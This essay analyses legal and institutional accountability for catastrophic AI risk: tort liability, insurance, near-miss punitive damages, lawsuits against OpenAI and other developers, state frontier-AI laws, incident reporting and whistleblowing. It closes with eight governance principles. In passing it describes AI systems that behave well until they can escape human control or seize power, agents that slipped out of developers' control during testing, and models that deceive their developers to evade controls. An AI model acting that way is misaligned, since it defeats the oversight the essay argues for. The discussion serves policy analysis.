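A company may have to pay for the harm its dangerous project causes, even if it had good reason to go ahead. The norm is that whoever creates a risk for gain should bear its cost. Suppose a factory makes $5 million a year by dumping waste that does $8 million of damage downstream. If its owners have to pay for the damage, they will clean up or close, and no official has to decide in advance which would be better.

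The norm rests on both fairness and deterrence. Fairness requires the company to pay the victims, while deterrence only requires it to pay, whoever receives the money. California appealed to fairness when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. Its Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that computer users should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

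### Negligence and strict liability

After most accidents, a victim who wants compensation must prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A defendant should take a precaution if its cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

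B < P × L

A company was negligent if it went without a $2 million monitoring system that would have removed a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss, because the system cost less than the $10 million in expected harm it would have prevented.

Following common practice is not a complete defence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugs lacked one too, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. An AI developer therefore cannot excuse a missing safeguard just by showing that its competitors lack it. Kierans and colleagues also argue that voluntary safety standards already have legal force, since courts can use them to judge what is reasonable. That is probably right, though a court could decide that a standard is too weak.

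The main weakness of negligence is that the victim has to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. If nobody knows how to make a model reliably safe, there may not be one. A developer could take every known precaution, release a model that still had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and owe nothing if the disaster happened. Courts in negligence cases rarely ask whether a company should have undertaken the activity at all.

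Strict liability makes the defendant pay even if it was careful. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, lists six factors for courts to weigh. Training a frontier model fits some of them much better than others:

| Factor favouring strict liability | Training a frontier model |
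|---|---|
| High risk of some harm | Disputed, but harder to deny after the incidents of 2026 |
| Any harm is likely to be great | Fits well, by some chief executives' own account |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Fits well, since no known method is reliable |
| The activity is uncommon | Fits well, although *using* AI is very common |
| The activity is unsuited to its location | Hardly matters, since the harm can spread anywhere |
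| The danger outweighs the value to the community | Disputed, and probably the developers' best defence |

A court could reasonably decide either way. Makers of defective products can also face strict liability, and The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that two of the ten counts in Florida's June 2026 suit are for product liability. But product liability would not help a victim such as Hugging Face, which was harmed by a test, not by a product anyone had sold.

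Strict liability can also cover harm that other people do with a company's technology. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' security was inadequate. By the same rule, an AI company that guarded its model's weights badly would be liable for harm a thief caused with them.

### Why a company can ignore most of a catastrophe

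All these rules assume that the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $1 trillion. But the company can pay at most $1 trillion if the disaster happens, so its expected cost is 1% of that, or $10 billion. It bears one hundredth of the expected cost of its decision, and the public bears the rest.

This changes what is profitable. If a delay would cost the company $20 billion and halve the risk, it would spare the public $500 billion in expected harm but save the company only $5 billion in expected losses. A company that cared only about money would therefore refuse to delay. It would also have no financial reason to make the disaster smaller, because it would be bankrupt whether the harm came to $2 trillion or $100 trillion.

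The calculation shows that the threat of damages adds very little to whatever care executives would take anyway. They may still turn down some profitable gambles, because they care about more than money.

### Insurance and the nuclear model

Many countries require drivers to buy insurance, so that victims can collect even if the driver at fault is poor. Insurance can also make people more careful, because an insurer can charge reckless customers more or refuse to cover them. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* describes a proposal by the legal scholar Gabriel Weil to require more insurance from developers whose models have more dangerous abilities. Such a rule would have to stop developers from buying the insurance from their own subsidiaries, because that would add no money to pay victims and no outside scrutiny of the developer.

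Insurance works when only a few customers have accidents at the same time. No insurer could pay for a disaster that cost as much as the world produces in a year. Anthropic has warned investors that losses from a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Insurers are also becoming reluctant to cover ordinary AI losses. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that they lack the data on the frequency and size of losses needed to set prices.

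The United States dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. A reactor operator must buy private insurance, currently $500 million for each large site. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. They owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether to compensate the remaining victims. Kierans and colleagues credit the arrangement with ensuring quick payment, but note that capping liability does not limit the harm. Japan's government has put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than 20 trillion yen, roughly ten times the American cap.

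CSIS, a Washington research organisation, wants Congress to prepare a similar layered scheme for AI and introduce it in stages. Kierans and colleagues think a cap could reward developers that accept certification. But a cap also weakens deterrence. For the $1 trillion company in the example, a $16 billion cap would reduce the expected cost from $10 billion to $160 million. A cap is tolerable for reactors because a regulator separately limits the danger and can close a plant. Without such a regulator, a cap for AI would mostly subsidise risk-taking. The shared contributions are better to copy because they give each company a financial reason to care whether its competitors are safe.

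### Weil's near-miss damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's actual loss. American courts mostly reserve these for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would also allow them when the developer was neither malicious nor reckless. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI explains that courts cannot enforce a judgment after an uninsurable catastrophe, so they can charge for the risk only after a near miss.

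Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of a drug company's AI system that turns out to have harmful aims but does only limited damage. A system that understood its situation better might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control. Ordinary damages would compensate the people actually hurt, but would not account for the greater harm the developer had risked.

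Weil wants developers to expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause, as *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains. In simplified form, if a catastrophe has probability q and would cause harm L, and a near miss has probability n, the punitive damages for a near miss should be:

D = qL / n

Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $100 trillion in harm, which is $1 billion in expected harm, and a 10% chance of a near miss. The punitive damages for a near miss would be $10 billion. The developer would expect to pay 10% of $10 billion, or $1 billion, and would have a reason to spend up to that much to remove the risk.

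This ingenious idea has the same limit as ordinary liability when the risk is large. If the chance of catastrophe is 1%, the formula gives damages of $10 trillion, which a company worth $1 trillion cannot pay. The most it could expect to pay for near misses is 10% of $1 trillion, or $100 billion. That is ten times its expected cost under ordinary liability, but only a tenth of the expected harm. With these figures, the scheme can make a company pay for all the expected harm only if the chance of catastrophe is at most 0.1%.

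Courts would also have to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. Aaronson's friends gave probabilities of doom that differed by a factor of 500, and damages based on them would differ by the same factor. American constitutional law is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the victim's loss. An award of $10 billion for a $1 million loss would be 10,000 times the loss. A statute setting out the formula in advance might help, but the Court might not accept it.

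Another objection is that companies might prevent embarrassing small accidents and leave the large danger alone. Weil accepts this in a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and proposes making punitive damages depend heavily on how far reducing the small harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. If a developer could have prevented an accident with a simple filter that did nothing about the larger danger, the punitive damages would be low. This is the right principle, but it requires courts to know how the two risks are connected, which researchers often don't know.

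Weil also concedes that the scheme will not deter catastrophes that are unlikely to follow a near miss. One example is an AI system that behaves well until it can seize power. Near-miss damages would be a useful addition for dangers that give some warning, but preventing the others requires someone with the authority to stop a company beforehand.

### California's suit against OpenAI

A court can sometimes do this with an injunction, an order to act or to stop acting. Unlike damages, an injunction can work even if the company could never pay for the harm. In November 2026, both the state of California and a group of nonprofits asked the same San Francisco court for injunctions against AI developers.

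California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. Bonta alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, with their usual protections removed, in an environment that could not contain them. He also accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards, breaking its own internal policies and refusing to give investigators detailed information. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27.

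The suit relies on two general laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law protects rights that a whole community shares, such as the use of a road or river. California is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also wants restitution and the profits from the practices, plus a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, OpenAI's foundation and its operating company. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement or every customer misled, but the court's orders would probably matter more than the penalties.

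OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July. These are real improvements, but they don't rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people beforehand. It also doesn't help OpenAI much that other laboratories have the same problem, as the tugboat case illustrates.

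### The nonprofits' suit to halt frontier development

Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. The nonprofits also rely on the Unfair Competition Law and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, but they ask for much more. They want a judge to stop all five companies from developing or deploying new AI models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the nonprofits consider unlawful, including building superintelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves.

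Much of the case consists of the companies' own warnings. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk on the dangers of AI and cites Anthropic's statement about insurers. Meta declined to comment, and Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026) reports that the other companies did not immediately respond.

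The warnings make it hard for the companies to argue that nobody could have foreseen a disaster, but they are weaker evidence that any particular practice is illegal. A judge may also feel that legislators should decide whether to halt a whole industry. Lawyers were already sceptical in September, when Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* considered whether anyone could sue before a disaster happened.

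Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property themselves. The nonprofits argue that they had to divert resources from other work to respond to the danger. This argument has some promise, because California's Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association in 2023. But even if it succeeds, the nonprofits would still have to show that the companies broke the law.

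Other states want narrower orders. In September, Florida asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had further safeguards. Eight states that sued in October want to stop it from building self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. Conditional orders like these seem more likely to succeed than a complete halt, and they put the burden of proof on the developer.

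### What state laws require

Three states have passed laws specifically about frontier developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a safety framework and follow it. They can change the framework but must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

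SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. A large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for making such a statement or for misstating whether it is following its framework. The ban does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. It also would not cover slogans too vague to be false, such as "we take safety seriously".

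New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires developers above the same revenue threshold to publish safety frameworks. The state can sue them for false statements or failing to report, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028 and could reveal false claims that regulators would otherwise miss.

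A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company these laws cover, and a far smaller share of the leading developers' revenue. The laws are more useful for putting companies' claims on record, where courts and investors can compare them with the facts. American securities law already gave investors some protection by penalizing companies that mislead them about important risks. This helps explain why Anthropic's filing to sell shares warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

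Lawsuits could make companies less frank, since a chief executive who had never mentioned extinction would have given the nonprofits less to quote. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by punishing false reassurance much more severely than candid warnings.

Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals to create a federal regulator that could block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law by early December. One of the proposals, the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

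### Reporting incidents

A company is answerable for a decision when it has to explain that decision to somebody who can check the explanation and act on it. A company can pay a fine without doing so. Being answerable matters even when no sum of money would be enough to make up for the harm.

Incident reports are most valuable after near misses, while there is still time to learn from them. SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts as a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so whether OpenAI had to report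 it would depend on that category. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a definition that would cover any theft of a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt. That is an improvement, and loss of control should also be covered whether or not it causes injury.

New York's deadline is stricter, at 72 hours. But a short deadline doesn't help if the company has not noticed the incident. Anthropic did not discover a January incident until August, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI learned of the July attack only when Hugging Face told it. A duty to report therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor, because otherwise the companies that monitor least will report the fewest incidents.

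Weil's proposal also discourages reporting, since a company that might owe $10 billion for a near miss has a strong reason to hide it. American aviation handles a milder version of this problem by letting pilots report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA. The regulator usually waives the penalty if the mistake was unintentional. An AI law could similarly reduce the damages for companies that report an accident promptly and completely, and keep the full amount for companies that conceal one.

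### Protecting staff who speak up

Staff are often the only people who know that a company is hiding something. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped these agreements after they became public. In June 2024, Saunders and other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and for a promise not to punish staff who went public if that failed.

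SB 53 protects some whistleblowers at AI developers. A developer may not punish covered employees for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. However, the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed strange messages between agents would have to rely on California's general law, which protects employees who report suspected violations of the law. That leaves a large gap, because much of what is dangerous about frontier AI is legal.

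Companies reasonably fear that a disgruntled employee will leak trade secrets or instructions for a weapon. Reports to a regulator that can keep secrets largely address this fear, and the law should protect employees who make them, whatever their job. Managers heard the Challenger engineers' concerns and approved the launch anyway, which suggests that an internal reporting channel is not enough.

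### Naming the person who decides

In a large company, responsibility for a dangerous decision can be hard to locate. The safety team may report a risk, a committee may note it and the chief executive may rely on the committee, so nobody clearly decides to accept the risk. Banks had this problem after the 2008 financial crisis, and Britain responded by requiring them to specify what each senior manager is responsible for. Regulators can fine or ban a manager who fails to take reasonable steps. American law similarly requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying false ones.

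A frontier developer could name one person who must sign each decision to train, use or release a dangerous model. By signing, that person would confirm that they had read the evidence, including any objections from staff, and judged the risk acceptable. A regulator could then punish a false statement before any accident happened. A company's insolvency can also leave damages unpaid, but it doesn't protect an executive from a ban or a prison sentence.

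The Florida Attorney General wants the court to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable for what the state calls reckless and wilful conduct. Altman has much less money than OpenAI, so holding him liable would do little to compensate victims of a large disaster, but it might make other chief executives more careful.

A company might name a scapegoat, such as a safety officer who signs the forms but cannot stop a release, so the named person must have the power to refuse a release. In most companies that person is the chief executive, who is also likely to gain or lose a lot of money depending on the decision.

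## How to write principles independently of the companies

If the principles for judging how AI companies handle catastrophic risk are drawn from the companies' own safety frameworks, they will probably be ones every leading developer already accepts, such as "test models for dangerous abilities, and add safeguards when you find them". The frameworks are the quickest source, and they are detailed and written by people who know the technology. But they rarely contain a limit on absolute risk, so a drafter who starts with them may never consider one. Looking for what the companies have in common wouldn't help much either, because Ziosi and colleagues find that the safety practices emerging among frontier developers are often out of line with established risk management, and may even undermine it.

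### Why the principles should come first

People tend to adjust their standards to suit a candidate they already favour. Uhlmann and Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, asked participants to assess men and women for jobs that people associate with one sex, such as police chief. Participants favoured the man for police chief by deciding that the job needed whatever strengths he happened to have, not by crediting him with different strengths from the woman. If he had more formal education, for example, they rated education as more important. The bias disappeared when participants committed to the criteria before learning the applicant's sex.

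A drafter who admires one AI company could easily decide that outside evaluators matter most because that company has them. Saunders, the former OpenAI researcher, avoided this in 2024 by writing his principles before he read Anthropic's position on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Anthropic had persuaded legislators to remove a proposed state body, the Frontier Model Division, arguing that its mandate was too vague and that it might harm innovation. Saunders saw at once that this conflicted with his principle of seeking broad authority. He admits that the new body might have worked badly. But someone who had started with Anthropic's letter might have thought only about the proposal's flaws, not about who else would represent the public.

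Omissions are also hard to notice in a document that defines its own standards. An early draft of OpenAI's safety framework defined a "Critical" level of risk, which included models that could help cause millions of deaths, but it did not specify whether OpenAI would release such a model. When the gap came up, a senior executive asked, in effect, whether Saunders couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release these models unless the company could first reduce the risk, and OpenAI adopted one.

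Almost everyone who writes principles now knows something about what the companies think. A drafter can still publish a dated first version and give a reason for every later change. That a particular company would pass or fail is not a good reason. Medical researchers do something similar when they register what a trial will measure before they see the results.

### Looking for agreement between different routes

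A drafter should derive the principles in several ways and see where the results agree. One way is to start from moral theory, and another is to study how other dangerous fields govern themselves, since people in those fields have had decades to discover which rules they need.

In 2006 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) replaced three older sets of nuclear principles with a single set of ten. The agency began drafting them in 2000 and sought a consensus among all its member states, according to its *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006). After scientists created bird flu strains that spread through the air between ferrets, the philosopher Michael Selgelid wrote eight principles for research that makes viruses more dangerous. His *Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) first reviews several ethical theories and the rules for medical experiments and quarantine. Rayner and colleagues (2009)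 sent a British parliamentary committee five draft rules for geoengineering, now called the Oxford Principles.

| Norm | IAEA on nuclear safety | Selgelid on virus research | Rayner on geoengineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public authority | Governments have a role in safety | Decisions should reflect citizens' values | Public participation, and governance before deployment |
| Benefit | Activities must yield an overall benefit | Benefits should outweigh risks | Regulation as a public good |
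| Reducing risk | Highest level of safety reasonably achievable | No less risky study would do as well | No separate principle |
| Evidence | No separate principle | Better evidence on risks, benefits and public values | Open publication and independent assessment |
| Fairness | Nobody bears an unacceptable risk | Fair sharing of burdens, and compensation | No separate principle |

The three lists agree most clearly on public authority and on benefit. None includes a right to go ahead because somebody else would do it worse. They also differ from the companies' usual arrangement on who decides. International nuclear rules, as summarised in training material from Tokai University (2025), make the operator mainly responsible for safety but require governments to set up an independent regulator.

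Agreement between sources is weaker evidence when they rely on one another. If a philosopher defends a risk limit by citing nuclear practice, nuclear practice can't also count as independent support for the philosopher's view. Two safety arguments that share an assumption aren't fully independent either. Keeping only the principles that all the sources share can also leave out true ones. A drafter in 1850 who kept only what law and philosophy agreed on would have omitted votes for women. Principles with narrower support therefore belong on the list too, if the drafter marks them as contested.

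### Agreeing without knowing one's role

Another way is to imagine what people would accept if they did not know which side of the risk they would be on. The American philosopher John Rawls developed this idea for choosing the basic rules of a society. In his "original position", people agree on principles from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics, psychology and science, but not their own wealth, sex, talents, religion or values, so nobody can tailor the principles to suit themselves.

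The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* contrasts this with John Locke's social contract, in which everyone knows their own position. Property-owning men could use their advantage to get the others to give up their political rights, leaving only themselves able to vote. A developer that negotiates safety rules while it holds the technology, the data and most of the experts has a similar advantage.

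Applied to AI, the veil would leave people knowing that the technology might cure diseases or cause a catastrophe, but not whether they will be a chief executive, a patient waiting for a cure, a farmer in a country with no AI industry, or somebody born in 2100. Rawls designed the veil for a society's main institutions, not for company policy, so this stretches his idea. Still, people in that position would have good reason to insist that somebody without a stake in the project check the evidence. The check would protect them if they turned out to be the farmer, and would be a small burden if they turned out to be a chief executive whose product was safe.

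People behind the veil might not agree on how much risk to allow. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose whatever gave the highest average welfare. On the scale used earlier for the vaccines, a healthy life is worth 10 and death is worth 0. If a project had a 2% chance of killing everyone, people who chose as Harsanyi expected would accept it as long as it otherwise raised every life above about 10.2, because 0.98 × 10.2 is roughly 10. People who cared most about the worst position they might end up in, as Rawls expected them to, would probably refuse. Amartya Sen has objected that the veil is compatible with several reasonable principles, and that seems right here. The veil supports rules about who checks and who decides much better than it supports any particular limit on risk.

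### Adjusting principles and judgements to each other

Rawls also gave the name "reflective equilibrium" to the way most moral philosophers work. They start with judgements about cases, look for principles that explain them, and revise whichever seems less secure when the two conflict. For example, Saunders's tenfold margin could allow gambles that Saunders himself would reject, so it needs a separate limit on risk. Sometimes the judgement should be revised instead. The judgement that a one-in-a-million risk wrongs nobody seems less secure when a polluter imposes that risk on each of a million people who drink from the same river, because on average one of them will be harmed.

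A drafter should be selective about which opinions to start from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that Rawls wanted judgements from people who are calm and reasonably well informed, and who do not stand to gain or lose from the answer. Nobody fully meets the last condition when the danger is human extinction. But an executive with a fortune in company shares also has a financial stake that most people lack, so a drafter should give less weight to that executive's sense of what is acceptable.

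Narrow reflective equilibrium only makes people's initial opinions consistent. The wide version, which Rawls preferred, also tests them against rival principles, the arguments for those principles, and scientific findings. A group with a shared blind spot can still reach a coherent view, so a drafter also needs checks from outside the group.

### Turning a principle into a test

A principle needs a test that two people who disagree about AI could apply to the same documents with the same result. "Has the company published the highest chance of catastrophe it will accept?" is such a test. "Act responsibly" is useless as a standard because no company would admit to failing it. The proponents of the Oxford Principles also tied them to decisions. REF's *Guiding the Governance of Climate Geoengineering RD&D, Using the Oxford Principles* describes "stage gates" between a concept, a prototype, a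 field trial and use. Researchers must show how they have addressed all five principles before they pass each gate. An AI developer could do the same before training, internal use and release.

### Checks for bias

The simplest way to check a draft principle is to apply it to someone other than the AI company. If a virologist wanted to make a deadly flu strain easier to catch, on the grounds that a less careful laboratory would otherwise do so first, most people would want far more evidence than the virologist's word. Anyone who would accept the same argument from an AI company needs to identify a relevant difference between the two cases, and there may be one. It is also useful to apply the principle to one of the company's rivals or to a nuclear operator. The check can also reveal hostility towards AI companies. A rule against every risk that nobody can quantify might sound right for AI,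 but it would also stop a good deal of ordinary vaccine research.

Hiding the company's name does much the same when the drafter reads documents. A colleague can remove the names from several companies' statements, shuffle them, and reveal each source only after the drafter has assessed the statement. A specialist will still recognise Anthropic from a mention of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the method works better with reviewers who do not follow the industry.

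A drafter should also consider whether a company could state its reason in public. A developer could say that it withheld a test result because the details would help somebody build a weapon. It could hardly say that it rated a danger as low because a higher rating would have delayed a product. The facts may have to stay secret in both cases, but the developer would need to hide its reason only in the second. The people at risk can't distinguish a company with a beneficial secret rule from one with a self-serving one. That is a reason to require public principles even if a secret rule might sometimes have better results, as some utilitarians, including Henry Sidgwick in the nineteenth century, have argued.

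The remaining check is to imagine every firm acting on the same principle. If one developer keeps a safety technique secret to protect its lead, it may gain a little time. If they all do, each has to rediscover every technique, and some will release models before they finish. The weakness of this check is that real firms won't all comply. Rawls assumed that everyone would, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Original Position* discusses critics who think this makes his theory a poor guide to an unjust world. "Stop if the risk is above the limit" works very well if everyone follows it, but might do harm if only the most careful company does. A drafter should therefore run the check again with one reckless firm that ignores the principle.

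### Saunders's list

Saunders began with an imaginary case. He pictured himself as a physicist on the Manhattan Project and looked for rules that would have served him well there even if he had been mistaken. He arrived at eight:

1. Seek the broadest and most legitimate authority that the circumstances allow.
2. Impose no significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit.
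3. Have an exit strategy when racing.
4. Keep accurate intelligence about the race at all times.
5. Weigh the harm of an opponent's victory against the risks of racing.
6. Seriously attempt alternatives to racing.
7. Give no power to people or structures that nobody can hold accountable.
8. Notice when you can't uphold your own principles.

The rule about accountability comes from what happened to the atomic scientists. Einstein and Leo Szilard had together alerted Roosevelt, but by 1945 they had no control over the bomb. Szilard organised a petition asking that Japan be given the chance to accept or refuse stated terms of surrender before the bomb was used. It never reached President Truman, and the general in charge of the project responded by looking for evidence that Szilard had broken the law.

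The final rule is more for staff than for companies. Saunders lists some warning signs, such as having information withheld from them or seeing bad decisions go uncorrected, and thinks the safest default for staff who see these signs is to leave, as he did.

Imagining a different case helps drafters escape the assumptions of their own workplace, but the choice of case affects which principles they write. The bomb was a weapon, and the main danger was that people would build and use it. Saunders says that he fears the harm from acting more than the harm from not acting. If he had pictured himself at a vaccine company during a pandemic, he might have added a rule about the harm of delay. Drafters should try at least one case where the main danger is acting and one where it is delay.

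### Lists that groups have written

The best-known AI principles came from a conference at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers collected existing proposals, surveyed the attendees, revised the list, and had small groups discuss it. They kept the 23 principles that at least 90% of attendees supported. One organiser, Anthony Aguirre, told Gizmodo that they wanted a diverse group but also "to ground the process in the expert knowledge of the AI developers".

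The 90% rule made the result hard to dismiss as the work of a faction, but it also let any group with more than a tenth of the votes block a principle. This may be why one principle says only that people should manage advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", which a developer could agree to without changing anything.

At another Asilomar conference, in April 2026, more than 100 experts, some of them from the AI industry, discussed how AI affects nuclear and biological security, but the conference secretariat adopted the seven principles itself. The text is much more demanding. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) gives frontier developers a "special responsibility" to anticipate such risks and to assess new abilities before release. It adds that the companies' legal and financial obligations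 should reflect the "overriding priority" of preventing extinction. The drawback of this method is that nobody outside the secretariat has promised to follow the principles.

Under Selgelid's list, unlike the others, a study can satisfy a principle to a greater or lesser degree. He thinks a condition such as "the risks must be manageable" is too vague to be a pass-or-fail test, and that strict conditions might rule out research that could prevent something worse. He would instead have a study do as well as possible on all eight principles. The IAEA is stricter about its ten principles, and requires every relevant one to be applied appropriately.

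Selgelid is right that most of these matters come in degrees. But if strength in one area can always make up for weakness in another, a company could use the promise of a large benefit to excuse having no outside review. Some principles therefore need a minimum that companies have to meet however well they do on the others.

### Eight principles for companies that endanger the public

The following list draws on all these routes. Each entry gives the reason for the principle, a test and the main exception.

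1. **Authority.** A company should seek the broadest legitimate authority before it takes a catastrophic risk, because the people in danger cannot consent one by one. It passes if somebody who has no financial stake, and whom it can't dismiss, is able to block training and internal use as well as release. Emergency steps that only reduce danger, such as shutting a model down, need no permission.

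2. **A limit.** The company should set a maximum chance of catastrophe and stay below it. Without one, a large enough promise could justify almost any gamble, and small risks could add up unnoticed. Anyone can check whether it has published a figure, along with the period and activities covered. It may exceed the limit briefly, under strict controls, to remove a greater danger that already exists.

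3. **Benefit and precaution.** People who bear a risk should share in what it brings, and should not face more of it than necessary. The company should be able to point to a written decision that identifies who gains, lists the safer alternatives, including delay, and explains why it rejected them. It can skip a precaution whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm prevented.

4. **Evidence.** The developer has the model and the data, so it should have to show that a step is safe enough before taking it. The test is whether a written safety argument existed beforehand and whether independent reviewers found significant holes in it. Critics must still describe a believable route to disaster, since nobody can refute every conceivable fear.

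5. **Candour.** What the company tells the public about risk should match what it knows, because nobody can hold it to account otherwise. Reviewers who have seen the internal evidence can report whether the public version would mislead a careful reader, and regulators can check whether it disclosed its near misses on time. Details that would help an attacker should go only to a regulator.

6. **Competition.** A company may cite worse rivals only while it is trying to end the race, since it is part of the danger that its rivals cite in turn. It should have made a public offer to stop or slow down on stated terms, with inspection. If the others refuse, a careful developer whose exit would raise the total risk may continue, at the slowest pace that keeps the risk down.

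7. **Payment.** Whoever takes a risk for gain should pay for the harm. An observer can compare the company's capital and insurance with the largest loss it describes to investors. No company could pay for the worst catastrophes, so for those the principle has to give way to prior limits and outside authority.

8. **Answerability.** One person with the power to refuse should sign each dangerous decision, because responsibility otherwise disappears into committees. The signature is easy to check, and so is whether every employee may report a danger to a regulator without punishment. The protection need not extend to publishing trade secrets or instructions for a weapon.

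### Which of these are widely shared

The case for the principles on evidence, candour, payment and answerability depends little on which moral theory one holds. A utilitarian supports them because they prevent harm, and a contractualist or a defender of rights supports them because the people in danger have a claim to them. People disagree about details, such as whether a careful company should pay for an accident it couldn't have prevented, but few would defend a company that hid its test results.

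Each of the other four has a part that is widely accepted and a further part that is disputed. For example, almost everyone accepts that a company must obey a legitimate regulator. The further duty to seek authority where the law requires none rests on democratic or republican ideas, and someone who cares only about outcomes would drop it if the company's judgement were better than the public's.

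A fixed limit is harder to defend to people who maximise expected value, though they might accept one as protection against errors in their calculations. Everyone has reason to want cheap precautions, but the requirement that those at risk share in the benefit depends on a view of fairness like Hansson's. The principle on competition is the most contested. Someone who looks only at marginal risk would let a company race whenever its presence lowered the total risk, even if it had not offered to stop.

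### Objections to the method

One objection is that nobody is neutral. The National Institutes of Health explicitly asked Selgelid for neutral analysis, as the slides in its *Examination of Ethical Issues Associated with GOF Studies* (2016) show, but it had funded the ferret experiments. The IAEA exists partly to promote nuclear energy. The Future of Life Institute now campaigns against superintelligence, and Saunders had lost trust in OpenAI's leadership by the time he wrote.

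All of this is true, and it is the reason for using several routes and a dated draft. Biases do less damage when they point in different directions. Impact Ethics' *Pathogens of Pandemic Potential* (2024) describes a task force of 29 researchers, convened by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, who disagreed about the merits and dangers of pathogen research but still endorsed a common framework for governing it. A principle that both a company's defenders and its critics accept is more credible than one from a single author who claims to have no opinion.

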